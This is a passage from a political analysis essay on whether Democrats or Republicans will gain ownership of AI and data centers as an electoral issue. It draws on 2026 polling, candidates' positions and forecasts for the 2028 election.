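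He was more definite about what would follow a Democratic victory. In his polls, about 55% of voters say the political system and the economy need major, disruptive change, and around 7% say things are going well for them. Morris expected the voters who want change to put Democrats in charge, see little change, and then "punish the Democratic Party just as harshly". He also told Krugman in May that the 2028 House elections would be much closer than those of 2026, perhaps close enough for gerrymandering to give Republicans a majority with fewer votes than Democrats. He wasn't talking about AI in either case, but if he is right, any advantage Democrats gain from the AI issue while Trump is president may not last once they hold power.

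### Owning an issue

The political scientist John Petrocik introduced the theory of issue ownership in a 1996 study of presidential elections. A party earns a reputation on a problem by working on it for years, usually because the problem matters to the groups that support the party. Voters then assume the party will handle that problem better, even if they know nothing about its current plans. Democrats have long had this advantage on Social Security, and Republicans on crime. Petrocik argued that campaigns work less by changing minds about an issue than by getting voters to think about the issues their party already owns.

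Morris also described a temporary advantage that falls short of fully owning an issue. When something goes wrong, voters blame the party in office, and the opposition has the advantage on that problem until it has to govern.

A party can also gain by taking the more popular position. But suppose two candidates for governor both promise to make data centers pay for their own power. A voter can't choose between them on position. She may still trust one more to keep the promise, because his party has a history of fighting utility companies. Or she may vote against the one whose party is in office, because her power bill went up.

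### Whom voters trust on AI

Neither party has a reputation on AI yet. Navigator Research found that 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle it and 25% trusted Republicans more, while a majority trusted neither or didn't know. Many still trusted neither when Navigator asked in September 2026. In July, Pew found that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. Climate Power (2026), a clean energy advocacy group, reported that voters also trusted neither party on data centers or utility costs.

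Some voters agree with neither party on AI partly because of the general distrust of both parties that Morris found in November 2025. Another reason is probably that the parties have said so little about AI. When Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders' call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", only one answered directly. Voters who agree with neither party may not know what either one thinks.

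This makes AI more open than an issue like crime, where a party has to overcome decades of reputation. It also means the parties may first develop reputations on AI in the states. Climate Power's respondents saw a bigger role for state and local government on data centers than on the price of gas. A governor can also change the terms of a data center's electricity supply much sooner than Congress can pass a law on AI.

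### Whose position is more popular

Democrats and Republicans worry about AI to about the same degree, according to figures reported by GZERO Media, and Navigator found similar support in both parties for regulating it. They differ much more about having a data center nearby, as a July poll by Politico and Public First showed. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* broke down the poll's results by 2024 vote.

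| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (GZERO Media) | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 63% | 59% | 4 points |
| Oppose a data center within three miles of home (Washington Examiner) | 53% of Harris voters | 33% of Trump voters | 20 points |

Timing may explain part of the difference, since the surveys come from different months and opposition to data centers has grown faster among Democrats. Jobs may also divide the parties. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found that Democrats were the most worried about AI's effect on employment, while Republicans saw more upside in the technology.

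Many of the two-thirds of Trump's voters who didn't oppose a nearby data center had no firm view or didn't mind one, so the 20-point gap is weaker evidence of a party issue than it looks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked about data centers in people's area rather than within three miles, found majorities against them in both parties, including 69% of Democrats. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School Poll, said that data centers lack "a partisan friend". Republican voters are less opposed than Democrats, but few of them would reward a candidate for building one.

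The local ballot measures fit Franklin's remark. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted to restrict data centers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Democrats therefore hold the position that comes more naturally to their voters, but Republicans can easily copy it. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both grew more skeptical of data centers as their reelection votes approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Two races can't prove much, but these results are what one would expect if the national swing mattered more than a late change of position. They would also fit the theory of ownership if Texans didn't believe Abbott.

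### Blaming the party in office

The Democrats' clearest advantage on AI in 2026 was that Trump was president. In a September poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 57% of respondents said he had handled AI poorly and 23% said he had handled it well.

Trump had made himself easy to blame. In 2025 he signed an order that, as Reason (2026) noted, sped up federal permits for data centers and made some projects eligible for financial incentives. That December, he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, called this a gift to industry lobbyists, though they also complained that few leaders in either party were taking a strong stand. Trump later wrote in his "let Data Reign" post that a community would refuse data centers only if it wanted to be "backwards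 and poor", as Lumetta reports in *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*.

But the UMass result is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Morris told Krugman that Americans tend to react badly to whatever a president does, as they did under Biden. He put Trump's overall approval at 35% in May, and closer to 25% on prices and tariffs. The 23% rating on AI is consistent with those numbers. Someone who is angry about diesel prices but has no opinion about AI policy could well say that Trump has handled AI poorly.

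This advantage also depends on which party holds the presidency. After the November 2025 elections, Morris called anti-incumbent feeling the driving force in American politics. He advised Democrats to think about a second dimension besides left and right, from support for the system to opposition to it. He didn't apply this idea to AI, but it fits because much of the anger at AI is aimed at powerful people who seem to answer to nobody. An opposition party can share that anger more convincingly than a governing one.

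### The Democratic case

Most of the data center ads in 2026 came from Democrats, according to Nir. Their candidates' proposals varied a good deal. Ruddock (2026) reported in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere* that Democratic platforms in Texas included the subject all the way down the ballot. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wanted to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, said the country could not approve any more data centers until it had federal guardrails. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) notes that data centers weren't the centerpiece of El-Sayed's campaign but fitted its themes of populist economics and getting money out of politics.

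That may be the best way for Democrats to own AI as an issue, because it ties AI to older issues on which they already have a reputation. A report quoted by Goddard (2026), in *Environmental Group Bet on Data Center Backlash*, described Democrats and their allies making this kind of link to the cost of living. Cygnal found some support for this approach after the election, when it asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on. Voters placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, which Democrats have long campaigned against. Cygnal is a Republican firm, so it has no obvious reason to favor Democrats.

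Democratic fundraisers were already moving this way. According to Free Systems' *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain*, mentions of billionaires in the party's fundraising emails quadrupled in the weeks after Trump's second inauguration, where technology executives sat in the front row. The share of emails mentioning billionaires peaked at more than 20% and then held at around 15%. People on a party's mailing list are rarely swing voters, so this shows what moves donors.

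Other Democrats wanted to campaign on AI itself. NOTUS's *Progressives Bet AI Anxiety Will Win Them Elections* described candidates who ran on regulating the industry and protecting displaced workers. Mallory McMorrow, who also sought the Michigan Senate nomination, published an AI agenda that Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* called unusually detailed. At a brewery in a county that Trump had won by 24 points, a Presbyterian minister told her that AI was "the greatest replacement". McMorrow lost the nomination to El-Sayed, who had made data centers part of a broader argument. Many factors decide a primary, so her loss shows only that the agenda wasn't enough to win.

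### What divides Democrats

Sanders wants AI companies to stop. Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a *Newsweek* panel that a nationwide ban on data centers was a bad idea because some places need the development. David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, accepted new data centers as long as developers brought their own clean energy. The Daily Signal's *Data Centers, Polling, November Elections, and the Way Forward*, a conservative commentary, accused him of welcoming "a rush" of them. His Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, promised full local control. Based on the candidates' stated positions, a voter who wanted to keep data centers out had more reason to choose the Republican.

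Jobs are an even harder issue. Asked how the government should respond to workers' fears, Mamo said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet." He suggested training, and perhaps rules on layoffs caused by AI, but admitted that it would be hard to tell which layoffs those were. A party can promise to block or tax data centers, but it can't block software that does Carol's job. Democrats will have little more than sympathy to offer her until they have a policy that would help.

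Money has also kept Democrats quiet. The political network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with roughly $100 million in pledges. Its backers include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and its affiliates supported candidates in both parties, as Mills reported. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser quoted by Futurism, saw "a chilling effect" on campaigns because candidates who spoke up risked having $20 million spent against them. That threat may be weaker now. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI groups had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

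The Democratic coalition may not hold together around any one issue. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, found Democratic voters united against Trump but split over which issues matter most. Trump can't run in 2028, so the party will need to unite around something other than opposing him by then, and it is far from clear that AI will be that issue.

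### The Republican case

Republicans can choose between two arguments. Trump argues that data centers bring jobs and lower taxes, and that America has to stay ahead of China. The populist argument is that a town should decide for itself what gets built there, and that no Silicon Valley company should overrule it. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described this kind of opposition to Trump's policy a year before the midterms. By August 2026, Weigel (2026) wrote in *The year tech started losing* that the backlash had turned candidates in both parties into skeptics. He saw the same anger in a smaller fight over license plate cameras that use AI, where the complaint is about surveillance.

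The populist argument could give Republicans a real claim to the issue. If Yglesias (2026) is right in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* that people who dislike data centers are worried about local effects rather than AI, then the issue is mostly land and local control, and a Republican like Tiffany can sound natural talking about those. But every Republican who makes this argument has to explain why the party's president disagrees.

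Krugman asked why Trump had not at least pretended to worry. Morris was reluctant to read Trump's mind, but pointed out that tech billionaires were "practically his social circle" and that much of his information came from staff who spent all day on social media. Morris said a president in that position might not believe his stance is unpopular.

Trump's tone shifted that fall. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October he announced a task force on superintelligence. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A Republican running in 2028 could quote this record to support almost any AI policy, but it doesn't improve the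 party's reputation on AI.

### Forecasts for 2028

The Council on Foreign Relations forecast gives AI a large part in the next presidential election. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, similarly told the *Newsweek* panel that "we're just seeing the beginning of AI driving election cycles". He compared the backlash to the conflict that followed the Industrial Revolution. Because that conflict lasted decades, his comparison supports the idea that AI will matter for a long time, but not that it will peak in two years.

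The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* urges Democrats to side now with voters who are angry about AI. It argues that resentment over lost jobs could exceed the resentment of the North American Free Trade Agreement that helped Trump win in 2016. For this to decide the 2028 election, AI would have to displace many workers by that November, and the parties would have to offer them visibly different answers. Displacement on that scale is quite possible, but at the end of 2026 there was little sign of the parties offering different answers. Democrats were avoiding Axios's question, and Axios also reported that many Republicans were trying to prove they were against AI after courting its biggest companies.

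Anton Leicht's *Seductive Salience* predicts instead that AI politics "will be about politics, not AI". He doubts the common expectation that AI will soon rank beside the cost of living and abortion as an issue. The 2026 campaign looked much closer to his forecast. Candidates mostly used data centers to talk about bills, billionaires and Trump, and Democrats could win on those subjects without an AI policy.

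The history of NAFTA also suggests that the first party to take up AI may not be the one voters reward. In 1993 most House Democrats voted against the agreement and most House Republicans voted for it. But in 2016 the candidate who gained most from anger over it was Donald Trump, a Republican who attacked his own party's record.
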